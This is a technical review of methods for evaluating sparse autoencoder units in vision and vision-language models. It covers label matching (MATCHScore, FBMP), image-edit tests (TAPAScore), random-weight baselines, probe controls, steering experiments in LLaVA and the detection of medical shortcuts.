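### The best unit and the rest

For CLIP's final embedding, Matryoshka SAEs with about 20 active units per image had these scores:

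| Expansion factor | Units | Best unit | Mean | Worst unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1,536 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 6,144 | 0.93 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| 16 | 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| 64 | 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.12 |

At an expansion factor of 64, the best unit has a perfect score, but the average unit scores lower than at a factor of 1. The larger dictionary has 49,152 units instead of 768, so its highest score would tend to be higher even if its units were no better. A unit that is active on only two test images is scored by their similarity, so a pair of near-duplicates is enough for a score close to 1. Larger dictionaries did contain more units above any given score, which helps someone who wants a few clean units but not someone who needs a unit for one particular concept.

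The row without an SAE is also a weak baseline. Each of CLIP's own coordinates has some value on every image, so after rescaling, most pairs of images have similar weights. The score is then close to the average similarity of all the images, whatever the coordinate represents. That would explain why the coordinates' scores barely differ, and sparsity alone could account for part of the jump from 0.01 to 0.16.

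MS depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. With CLIP, the mean MS was 0.48 for the coordinates and 0.62 for the SAE with 3,072 units. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, explain this by measuring how similar images are on average. The mean cosine between two images was 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3. An MS of 0.5 is therefore high when measured with a DINO model but unremarkable with CLIP. The choice of encoder affects the ranking of units less, since CLIP scores agreed with people in the user study about as well as DINOv2 scores did.

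Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no outside encoder. They record which units are clearly active on each image, then take pairs of images that activate the unit being scored. For each pair, they divide the number of units active on both images by the number active on at least one, and average the results. This removes the outside encoder's bias, but the SAE is now evaluated using its own activations. A unit that responds to tennis would score well, because pictures of tennis also share courts, rackets and white clothes.

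A unit can be consistent and still have the wrong name. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked for the unit that best matched the label "sports ball" in COCO. The four images that activated it most strongly were all related to tennis, but one showed no ball. Measuring the images' similarity could not reveal this error, because they are similar.

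### Matching units with labels

Klotz and colleagues start from the human annotations in COCO, which cover 80 kinds of object, and in CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs labeled for 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern. They train four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 units, on CLS tokens from CLIP ViT-L/14 and from a small DINOv2 model.

They first set every activation to 1 if it is above zero and to 0 otherwise. They then use F1 to compare each unit's 1s and 0s with the labels for an attribute. In one-to-one matching, the unit with the highest F1 represents the attribute.

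One-to-one matching undervalues an SAE that has split a concept, since a unit for poodles finds only some of the dogs. Klotz and colleagues therefore also match each attribute with a small group of units, using a procedure they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP):

1. Begin with an empty group, and treat all images with the label as unexplained.
2. Find the unit whose answers agree best with the unexplained images.
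3. Add it to the group, which now reports the concept whenever *any* of its units is active (a logical OR).
4. If this doesn't raise the group's F1 against the full labels, drop the unit and stop.
5. Otherwise, remove the images on which the unit is active from the unexplained ones, and return to step 2 until the group has $k$ units.

They recommend $k = 3$. To choose a unit in step 2, they recommend $F_{0.5}$, a version of

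$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\, P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary F1. With $\beta = 0.5$ precision counts for more, which suits a group because other units can find the images that one unit misses, but no unit can cancel another's false alarm.

Take eight images, of which the first four show a dog, and an SAE with separate units for poodles and terriers:

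| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label "dog" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poodle unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grass unit has the highest F1 for dogs (0.75), compared with 0.67 for the poodle unit and 0.57 for the terrier unit, so one-to-one matching would pair dogs with the grass unit.

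FBMP starts with the poodle unit, whose perfect precision gives it an $F_{0.5}$ of 0.83, ahead of 0.75 for grass and 0.63 for terriers. The poodle unit misses labelled images 3 and 4. With only those two as targets, the terrier unit has an $F_{0.5}$ of 0.71 and the grass unit 0.28, so FBMP adds the terrier unit. Together the two units detect images 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.89. They detect every labelled image, so a third unit can't raise F1 and FBMP stops.

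Choosing by F1 in step 2 would have given the grass and terrier units, with a final F1 of 0.80. Taking the two units with the highest individual F1, grass and poodles, would have given 0.75, because the poodle unit adds no image that the grass unit missed.

The same thing happens in real SAEs. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 units on COCO, groups of the ten best individual units scored 0.16 above an untrained SAE, and FBMP scored 0.40 above the same baseline. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 units on CUB, half of the attributes needed five or fewer. A few needed more than ten, which they take as a sign that the SAE hadn't learned the attribute properly.

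The overall MATCHScore averages F1 over all $A$ attributes:

$$\text{MATCHScore} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} F1\Big(y_a, \bigvee_{l \in S_a} z_l\Big)$$

Here $y_a$ holds the labels for attribute $a$, $S_a$ is the group of matched units, $z_l$ holds the yes-or-no values of unit $l$, and $\bigvee$ means OR. The paper's formula has the AND sign, but its text and algorithm use OR.

### Would random weights score as well?

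The same labels are used to choose the units and to score them, so chance matches raise the SAE's score, and a larger dictionary makes them more likely. Klotz and colleagues found that the MATCHScore of an *untrained* SAE rose steadily as its size increased from 128 to 4,096 units. They subtract this score from that of the trained SAE of the same size and call the difference ΔMATCHScore.

They also checked which measures can tell trained SAEs from random weights, a test that Rocchi and colleagues' coverage fails. For this, they compared trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations:

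| Measure | What it compares | Untrained SAE against trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| MS | Similarity of a unit's images | Little difference |
| FMS | How well a few units predict a label | Little difference on CUB, lower on COCO |
| CKNNA | Each image's nearest neighbours before and after the SAE | Higher |
| MATCHScore | Units and human labels | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Responses to edited images | Near zero |

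The CKNNA result probably arises because random projections tend to keep nearby points close together, so an untrained SAE can preserve an image's neighbours without representing any concept. MS may stay high for a similar reason, since the images furthest along a random direction in the embedding space will often resemble one another. Pach and colleagues designed MS for single units, but Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all units, so their test doesn't show that MS is useless for comparing two units of the same SAE.

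Fully random weights are an easy baseline to beat. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on language models against harder baselines. They fixed either the decoder or the encoder vectors at random values, or let the decoder vectors move only slightly from their random starting values, and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting labelled concepts with a few units, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge.

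The second of those comparisons is a reason for caution about MATCHScore, which also relies on labels. An encoder trained around random decoder vectors can apparently learn to pick out much of what people label. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) reports a similar effect in embeddings of satellite images. Even with a frozen random decoder, each SAE unit matched far fewer kinds of land cover than each raw coordinate did, which would normally count as evidence that the units are monosemantic. The trained SAEs clearly differed only in reconstruction, where they left an eighth as much variance unexplained. Klotz and colleagues' checks don't include a frozen decoder, so we don't yet know whether their two measures would pass this stricter test.

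Labels do seem to help when the *model* is random. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that descriptions for SAEs trained on a language model with random weights can be nearly as good as those for a trained model. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for language-model SAEs, also shows only a small difference in description quality between trained and random models, but a large difference on most of the tests that use labels.

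### Changing one thing in the picture

To tell whether a unit responds to dogs or to grass, researchers need pairs of images that show the same lawn with and without the dog. Such pairs of photographs are rare, so Klotz and colleagues made their own with Flux2, an image-editing model.

For synCUB, Flux2 received a photograph of a bird and a reference picture showing the desired attribute. Its task was to change, for example, a solid breast to a spotted one while keeping the bird's identity and pose and the background. Every edit therefore adds one attribute and removes another. After checks, 2,933 of 3,063 pairs remained, covering 43 attributes.

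To make synCOCO, Klotz and colleagues used Flux2 to remove all instances of one kind of object, such as umbrellas, from a scene. They didn't add objects because the results would often look absurd, such as a car in place of a table. They kept 2,534 of 9,000 pairs, covering 79 of the 80 kinds of object.

They score the responses with the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore. Let $z$ and $\hat z$ be the yes-or-no answers before and after the edit, $I_{add}$ the units matched to the added attribute, and $I_{rem}$ those matched to the removed one. For each pair,

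$$\delta_{add} = \max_{i \in I_{add}} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I_{add}} z_i, \qquad \delta_{rem} = \max_{i \in I_{rem}} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I_{rem}} z_i$$

The maximum of several yes-or-no answers is the same as an OR. Each $\delta$ is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if nothing changes. With $\Delta$ for the averages over all pairs,

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}$$

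Suppose ten edits change a solid breast to a striped one. The group for "striped" switches on after six edits and off after one, so $\Delta_{add}$ is 0.5. The group for "solid" switches off after four and on after one, so $\Delta_{rem}$ is −0.3. The TAPAScore is 0.8. A perfect SAE would score 2 on synCUB but only 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added and $\Delta_{add}$ is set to 0. Scores on the two collections therefore aren't comparable.

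In the example with eight images, both groups of units had a high F1, but an edit would distinguish them. If Flux2 removed the poodle from image 1 and kept the lawn, the group of poodles and terriers would switch off while the group of grass and terriers stayed on.

### Larger dictionaries

On CUB, the dictionary size that best matched the labels differed greatly between SAEs, and the response to edits often followed a different course:

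| Embeddings | SAE | Best match with labels at | TAPAScore as the dictionary grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | BatchTopK | 512 units | Closely follows the match with labels |
| CLIP | Matryoshka | 256 | Closely follows the match with labels |
| CLIP | TopK | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| CLIP | JumpReLU | 4,096 | Roughly stable |
| DINOv2 | BatchTopK | 512 | Roughly stable |
| DINOv2 | Matryoshka | 256 | Highest at the largest sizes |
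| DINOv2 | TopK | 2,048 | Peaks at 256 to 512, then falls less sharply than with CLIP |
| DINOv2 | JumpReLU | 4,096 | Peaks at 256 to 512, then falls moderately |

These results are for FBMP; one-to-one matching consistently gave lower match scores. Every SAE matched the labels much worse than linear probes trained on the same embeddings, so the embeddings contain a lot of attribute information that a few units don't recover.

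On COCO with CLIP, the match between units and labels improved up to about 512 to 1,024 units, then mostly levelled off. Beyond that, the TAPAScore fell for BatchTopK and TopK, and it fell for JumpReLU at 4,096 units. The Matryoshka SAE kept improving up to 2,048 units, but its scores were lower overall. The decline was mild with DINOv2.

A larger dictionary can therefore agree better with the annotations and respond less well when the annotated thing changes. The bird photographs suggest one way this could happen. Birds of the same species tend to share attributes, so a unit for a species with a striped breast would match the label "striped breast" quite well. Editing the breast doesn't change the species, so the unit might well stay active. A larger dictionary has room for more such units.

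Across SAE types and sizes, a better match with labels correlated with a higher TAPAScore on the bird data. On COCO, the correlation was almost zero for FBMP and negative for one-to-one matching. Testing whether a unit responds to the object therefore requires edits on COCO, because the match score doesn't predict the result.

Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderately sized dictionaries are best and attribute the decline in larger ones to overcompleteness, meaning more units than the embedding has dimensions. But the best BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on CUB had 512 and 256 units, fewer than the dimensions of CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 1,024 in its hidden layers and 768 after the final projection.

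CUB also has only about 6,000 training photographs, or 1.5 for each unit in the largest dictionary. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, reconstruction error on test images rose with dictionary size, which Klotz and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Pach and colleagues trained on the far larger ImageNet, and their mean MS was highest at 3,072 units. Overfitting can't fully explain the results, because on COCO reconstruction kept improving while responses to edits got worse. Still, 256 or 512 units would be a poor default for an SAE trained on millions of images.

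In TopK SAEs with 1,024 units on CLIP, allowing 16 or 32 active units gave the best compromise between matching labels and responding to edits. Above 32, the match with labels dropped sharply.

### Missing and mistaken labels

A unit can only match a concept that somebody annotated. COCO has no label for grass, so a perfect grass unit would either go unmatched or be grouped under an object that often appears on lawns. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suspect that some unmatched units represent backgrounds or simple visual properties, and suggest that vision-language models could supply more labels. That would extend the list of concepts, but one model would then be tested against labels produced by another.

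Existing labels can also be wrong. In *SUB* (2025), the benchmark of generated bird pictures on which synCUB builds, human annotators agreed with the intended attribute in 94.0 per cent of the generated pictures, but with CUB's labels for the same attributes only 79.4 per cent of the time. Some of those disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes. But if a fifth of the labels were wrong at random, and 20 of 100 birds really had an attribute, the labels would mark 32 birds as having it, only 16 of them correctly, and a perfect unit would get an F1 of 0.62 against these labels.

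Klotz and colleagues found one clearly mislabelled image among those that most strongly activated the units for "striped breast". Other errors came from the units themselves. The units matched to "orange upperparts" mostly responded to birds with orange underparts, so they had captured the colour but not its location. For purple underparts, which are very rare in CUB, none of the four most strongly activating images showed the attribute. Bad matches also make the TAPAScore less reliable, because an edit then tests the wrong units.

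### Side effects of editing

The two images in each pair should differ in only one respect, but an editing model may change others. A classifier flagged 54 per cent of the synCUB pairs as doubtful. Klotz and colleagues reviewed those by hand and removed 130. In a later blind check of 150 unflagged pairs, reviewers rejected 10.7 per cent, so the team estimated the remaining error at roughly 10 per cent.

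That estimate may be too low for the whole collection. The blind check also covered 150 flagged pairs, and reviewers rejected 20.7 per cent of them. The original review had removed only about 8 per cent of the flagged pairs, so some of those it kept are probably faulty too. The synCOCO pairs are more reliable because a person approved each one.

Klotz and colleagues made the same before-and-after comparison for attributes that the edit should not have changed. On average, 21 per cent of these detections flipped on synCUB and 12 per cent on synCOCO. They describe this as low and conclude that indiscriminate changes can't explain the TAPAScores. The conclusion is reasonable, since flips in random directions would mostly cancel out in an average that keeps the sign, and the untrained SAE's TAPAScore was near zero.

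But one unwanted flip in five is a lot for a test meant to change a single attribute. Flux2 may have altered more of the bird than the breast pattern, or the units may respond to attributes other than the ones they are labeled with. A useful control would be to have Flux2 redraw the bird with the *same* breast pattern. Any flips in those pairs would come from the editing process.

### What yes-or-no activations leave out

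Reducing activations to 0 and 1 amounts to setting every detection threshold at zero. Suppose a dog unit scores 0.9 on a photograph of a dog and 0.1 after Flux2 has removed the dog. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit would correctly change from active to inactive. Under the TAPAScore, it is active both times, so its response counts as zero. A low TAPAScore can therefore mean either that the unit doesn't respond to the concept or that its activation falls but stays above zero when the concept is removed.

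Klotz and colleagues discard activation strengths because they regard a unit that responds weakly to one concept and strongly to another as insufficiently disentangled, and they want it to score badly. They also compared FBMP with a matching method that uses the full activations. On COCO, the two methods did about equally well with small and medium dictionaries. On CUB, the other method hardly beat an untrained SAE. FBMP had the better TAPAScore at almost every dictionary size on both datasets.

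However, the TAPAScore also treats activations as yes-or-no, so it favours units that FBMP chose by the same rule. A fairer comparison would give each unit its own threshold, tuned on separate images, or measure how much the activation changes. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) takes activation strength into account in language models by comparing the whole distribution of a unit's activations between concepts. A similar test with paired images could report the average drop in the dog unit's score when the dog disappears, alongside the score's usual variation between photographs without dogs.

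## What does a successful probe prove, and does the model use the concept?

Linear probes matched the human labels much better than SAE units did in Klotz and colleagues' tests. But if a probe can predict "boat" from CLIP's embeddings, this proves only that "boat" is decodable. The probe may have learned something that appears alongside boats, and the model may never use the information the probe found.

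### Controls for probes

A linear probe with 768 weights and an offset can fit almost any labelling of 500 images, including labels assigned by coin flip. A probe trained on coin-flip labels would be right about half the time on new images, so testing on held-out images exposes this kind of overfitting.

A probe that has memorised groups can still score well on held-out images, for example by recognising species to detect "striped breast". Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a control for the same problem in language. They gave each word a random label, the same one wherever it appeared, and trained a second probe to predict it. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

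For birds, the control would randomly assign each of 200 species to group A or B. If the "striped breast" probe were 88 per cent accurate and the control probe 80 per cent, selectivity would be only 8 points. Most of the first probe's accuracy could then come from memorising species, though the control can't prove this.

Another control is to train the same probe on embeddings from an encoder with random weights. These embeddings still contain some information about colour and brightness. If a probe for "lawn" is 85 per cent accurate on the untrained encoder and 90 per cent accurate on CLIP, CLIP's training accounts for only 5 points.

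Restricting the probe to a few units tests whether the concept is concentrated in them. A probe on the full embedding can detect "boat" by combining hundreds of weak clues. If one SAE unit achieves an F1 of 0.90 and the full embedding 0.92, that unit alone detects boats nearly as well as the full embedding. Researchers should choose the unit on one set of images and score it on another.

### A boat probe that has learned water

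None of these controls reliably separates boats from water, because a trained encoder represents both and a single unit could respond to either. The test images have to separate them. Suppose a probe has learned to report a boat whenever it finds water:

| Images | Ordinary collection | Balanced test set | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 190 | 100 | Right |
| Boat on land | 10 | 100 | Wrong |
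| Water without a boat | 40 | 100 | Wrong |
| Neither | 760 | 100 | Right |

The probe is 95 per cent accurate on the ordinary collection, with an F1 of 0.88, but 50 per cent accurate on the balanced set, which is no better than guessing.

This failure shows that the probe is a poor boat detector, but the embedding may still encode boats. In the ordinary collection, water predicted boats so well that learning the real concept would have corrected only 50 answers in 1,000. A new probe trained on balanced images might detect boats very well. But balancing removes only the correlations someone thought of, so the new probe could still rely on harbours or masts.

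*SAEBench* uses a similar design to test whether an SAE has separate units for two correlated concepts. The test trains a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so the classifier learns both gender and profession. It then deletes the SAE units that contribute most to predicting gender and measures how well the classifier tells professors from nurses in a balanced set. The score is

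$$\frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

where $A_{base}$ is the accuracy before the deletion, $A_{abl}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{oracle}$ the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the wanted concept. If deleting the water units raised a boat classifier from 60 to 80 per cent, and a properly trained probe reached 95, the score would be 20/35, or 0.57.

A related test, targeted probe perturbation, needs no correlated labels. It deletes the units for one concept and compares the drop in accuracy of that concept's probe with the average drop for other concepts' probes. If deleting the boat units lowers the boat probe's accuracy by 30 points and the others' by an average of 2, the score is 28 points. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks* introduced this test and also automated the deletion test, which had relied on people to choose the units.

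Targeted probe perturbation is a poor way to compare SAEs from a trained language model with SAEs from a randomly initialised one. According to *SAEBench*, probes on the random model start with much lower accuracy, so the drops in accuracy for the two models aren't directly comparable.

### Probing what the SAE kept

Probes can also measure what an SAE loses when it rebuilds an embedding. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a linear probe on CLIP's original embeddings to predict ImageNet classes, then gave it the rebuilt embeddings and counted how often its prediction stayed the same. With 6,144 units:

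| SAE | Same class predicted |
|---|---|
| ReLU, $\lambda$ = 0.003 | 99.4% |
| ReLU, $\lambda$ = 0.001 | 99.5% |
| TopK, $k$ = 64 | 93.0% |
| TopK, $k$ = 256 | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, more weight on small $k$ | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 99.5% |

The TopK SAE with $k$ = 64 left 17 per cent of the variance unexplained but changed only 7 per cent of the predictions, so much of what it lost didn't matter for choosing a class. The lost information might still matter for other concepts. For example, an SAE could discard all information about smiles without affecting this test, because no ImageNet class depends on them.

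The table reports agreement with the probe's earlier predictions, not accuracy. If the probe was right on 80 per cent of the original embeddings and 7 per cent of its predictions changed, its new accuracy could be anywhere from 73 to 87 per cent. The test also doesn't show how concepts are divided among individual units, since an SAE could preserve every prediction while spreading "boat" over 300 of them.

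### A few units against an ordinary probe

If SAE units correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and make fewer mistakes than one trained on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they ranked the SAE's units by the difference in average activation between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

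They compared two toolkits. The first had five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network, and the second added SAE probes to those five. For each task, they picked the method in each toolkit with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. This avoids trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test data.

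With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They gave no consistent gain when the team reduced the training set to as few as two examples or made one class rare. An SAE probe also did not beat logistic regression overall when some training labels were wrong, and it often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

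Translating the texts can make an accurate detector fail. One unit recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translation. It didn't activate on the French phrase at all, so changing the threshold wouldn't have helped.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a weak baseline can make SAEs look better than they are. On 60 of the tasks, they let the SAE probes use each unit's maximum over all tokens, while the ordinary probes still used only the last token. The SAE probes won 19.6 per cent of the time. When the ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens, through a learned weighted average, that figure fell to 8.7 per cent, so much of the apparent advantage had come from combining tokens rather than from the SAE units.

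SAE units helped the team find problems in the data. In a task that involved distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, a unit that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82 because the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop. But the team also found this flaw by running the ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at where it scored highest.

The evidence from vision looks more favourable at first. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained linear classifiers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes on CLS embeddings and on all the units of SAEs fitted to them. They then tested both on new kinds of pictures of the same classes. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

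| Test images | CLIP | CLIP, SAE units | DINOv2 | DINOv2, SAE units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 79.7 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.8 |
| New photographs | 70.2 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Sketches | 53.5 | 53.8 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 42.1 | 39.6 | 58.2 | 61.8 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 57.5 | 55.8 | 75.2 | 66.3 |

Olson and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that SAE features improve generalisation to new kinds of images. Averaged over the four new kinds, accuracy with SAE features fell slightly, from 55.8 to 55.4 for CLIP and from 67.6 to 66.7 for DINOv2. With a ResNet, the SAE did worse on every test set. The clearest gains are on photographs much like the training images.

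These gains may also depend on the training settings, which were the same for both classifiers. The team says more tuning might have improved the baseline. Extra width alone probably doesn't explain the gains, since SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty did about as well as the original embeddings.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 128 SAE units per task and tuned several competing methods. Olson and colleagues used every unit, compared them with only one lightly tuned method, and trained their SAEs on the same ImageNet images as the classifiers. Olson and colleagues tested a large classifier that takes the SAE's whole output, so their result doesn't show that a few units detect a single concept better than an ordinary probe. The results in earlier sections favour ordinary probes for that task. On COCO, for instance,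 Goldberg and colleagues' linear separators detected concepts much better than their best SAE units.

Individual units can still be informative even if they don't beat a probe. Olson and colleagues looked in DINOv2 for units that respond to a whole family of ImageNet classes, such as whales or woodwind instruments. For each unit, they found the smallest family in a standard word hierarchy that contained every class activating the unit, then measured how much of that family the unit covered. Coverage was above 99 per cent for 479 of 491,520 SAE units, 6 of 491,520 random vectors, and none of the original coordinates. This suggests that training produced some units that match real groupings, but only about one in a thousand.

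### Changing a unit in LLaVA

All of the tests so far leave the model alone. To find out whether a unit affects the model's output, researchers change its activation and compare the answers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE between LLaVA's image encoder and its language model. For every patch token, they set one unit to a chosen value $\alpha$, left the other units as they were, and passed the rebuilt tokens on. If the unit's natural activation is $f_k$ and its decoder vector is $p_k$, this changes the rebuilt token by

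$$(\alpha - f_k)\, p_k$$

Researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the activation of a unit for pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. They also lowered the activation of a unit for knives while LLaVA described a photograph of a cutting board. LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but it still described the board and the strawberries.

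For a broader test, they set units to 100 one at a time and asked LLaVA to describe the image in one word. They then used CLIP to compare that word with the 16 images that most activated the unit. Averaged over 1,000 units, with a white image as input, the similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Class names scored 0.283 with images of their own class and 0.185 with random images, so the increase was about half the gap between those two scores. The paper reports it as a 22 per cent improvement, measured relative to the starting value.

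These results show that the direction can cause LLaVA to mention a concept. They are weaker evidence that LLaVA uses the unit on ordinary photographs, because no real picture shows pencils in every patch. The knife experiment is closer to ordinary use, since the knives were really in the picture. But this SAE's activations are never negative in normal use, and setting one below zero removes the concept and also pushes the token in the opposite direction.

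### Beards, glasses and blonde hair

Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same kind of intervention to study a classifier built on CLIP. They trained a single linear layer to predict gender from CLIP embeddings of celebrity portraits in the CelebA dataset, and it reached an F1 of about 0.99. Then they raised the SAE units named "bearded", "glasses" and "blonde" and rebuilt the embedding. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction towards male, and raising "blonde" moved it towards female.

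If a linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot z + c$ and converts it to a probability, adding $\alpha p$ to the embedding changes the score by $\alpha\,(w \cdot p)$. The intervention therefore measures how closely the unit's decoder vector aligns with the classifier's direction for gender. The team interprets the levels at which the probabilities flatten out as a sign of how strong each association is, but some flattening is inevitable because a probability can't go above 1 or below 0.

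The result also has two possible explanations. The classifier may rely on beards, or the "bearded" decoder vector may contain a general male component, since nearly everyone with a beard in the training images was probably a man. This is the same problem as with boats and water. Adding a beard to a portrait and changing nothing else would help distinguish the two explanations.

### How many units are interpretable and can steer?

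Fewer than a fifth of the units that Kulkarni and colleagues scored were above average both at matching their names and at steering LLaVA towards them. The full breakdown shows how weakly the two properties are related:

| | Above-average steering | Below-average steering |
|---|---|---|
| Above-average interpretability | 18.84% | 19.87% |
| Below-average interpretability | 25.03% | 36.26% |

If the properties were unrelated, 17.0 per cent of units would fall in the top-left cell. Among the more interpretable units, 49 per cent were above average at steering, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. In a second LLaVA model, with a DINOv2 image encoder, the figures were 46 and 42 per cent. A good name is therefore a poor guide to whether a unit will steer.

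In some of the failures, forcing a unit named "canine" made LLaVA answer "computer", and forcing one named "toiletries" made it answer "strawberry". The "canine" unit was one that the team had added for chosen concepts. These added units matched their names better than the retained SAE units did, but they steered the model less well.

The exact percentages depend on the scoring. A unit with the wrong name scores poorly at steering even if it reliably produces some other concept. Interpretability also has no agreed measure, and Chiaburu and colleagues found that the usual scores for vision SAEs don't correlate with one another. A different score could put many of these units in another cell.

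### Shortcuts in skin-cancer predictions

A model may use a concept that nobody thought to test. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, search for such concepts by combining probes with the model's own sensitivity:

1. A CLIP model scores each image against up to 20,000 words.
2. For each word, a linear regression learns to predict those scores from the activations of the model under study. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a concept vector $v_k$.
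3. For each image, the method computes how a small step along $v_k$ would change the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant".
4. It averages these changes, repeats the process on resampled sets of images, and ranks the words whose effect is reliably different from zero.

The average in the last step is

$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla S(a_i) \cdot v_k$$

where $a_i$ holds the activations for image $i$ and $S$ is the log-probability of the answer. A probe's accuracy doesn't enter this formula. If the model ignores a direction, the gradient along it is zero, however well a probe can read the concept there.

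Janizek and colleagues first checked the method on OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model, which they fine-tuned on simple drawings. They controlled how often features such as squares or stripes appeared with a "positive" label, and measured each feature's real effect on the model's answers. The correlation between $\psi$ and the real effect was 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight feature pairs. The method failed for left versus right and top versus bottom. For two pairs, the expected words had no significant effect, so the team replaced them with top-ranked words, such as "loops" for hollow shapes. This probably made the results look somewhat better.

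They then designed a test to mislead methods that rely only on correlations. In training, one feature appeared in 10 per cent of positive drawings and 90 per cent of negative ones, so the models learned to count it against a positive answer. In the images used for the analysis, it appeared mostly in positive drawings. The new method identified the feature's effect as negative in 92 per cent of 60 fine-tuned models, while correlating CLIP's scores with the models' answers did so in only 18 per cent.

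The method ranked "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", a kind of bleeding under the skin, among the concepts that made OpenFlamingo more likely to answer "malignant" for photographs of skin lesions. Both names were wrong, because the images that scored highest on these vectors showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. Doctors mark lesions they already find suspicious, so the ink is a shortcut to the right answer.

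The team tested this by drawing four purple dots on computer-generated pictures of skin. Without example cases in the prompt, the dots raised the predicted probability of malignancy for both lighter and darker skin. With example cases, they raised it only for darker skin, as expected from the ranking. Whether a model relies on a shortcut can therefore depend on the prompt and the group of patients.

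A larger version of OpenFlamingo gave lower probabilities of malignancy when the concepts "neck" or "hair" were strong. The top images for these concepts showed faces and scalps, and generated pictures of faces and scalps also received lower predictions than pictures of plain skin. This comparison is less controlled than the one with the dots, because a face differs from a patch of skin in many ways. The generated pictures also contained no lesions, so they can't show how often the model would miss a real cancer on someone's face. On chest X-rays, a concept named "wiring" corresponded to pacemaker wires and ECG leads, which are another sign that doctors already considered the patient ill.

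### Why detection and steering come apart

A unit's encoder row and threshold determine what it detects. Steering by forcing the unit to a high value bypasses both and uses the unit's decoder vector instead.

Suppose every boat adds 1 to two coordinates of an embedding, $x$ and $y$, and the later layers write "boat" only when $x$ is above 0.5. A unit that reads and writes $y$ detects every boat, but setting it to 50 doesn't change the answer because the later layers don't use $y$. Another unit writes $x$ but misses every boat at sea because its encoder subtracts a signal for water. Its recall in the ordinary collection above would be at most 5 per cent, but setting it to 50 makes the model write "boat" every time.

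Steering can also work because the added vector is large. Suppose a unit's decoder vector has length 1 and a cosine of only 0.05 with the direction that the model uses for boats. At an activation of 50, it adds 2.5 along that direction, more than twice what a real boat adds in this example. A fair test would therefore use activations that occur on real images and include random vectors of the same length as a control.

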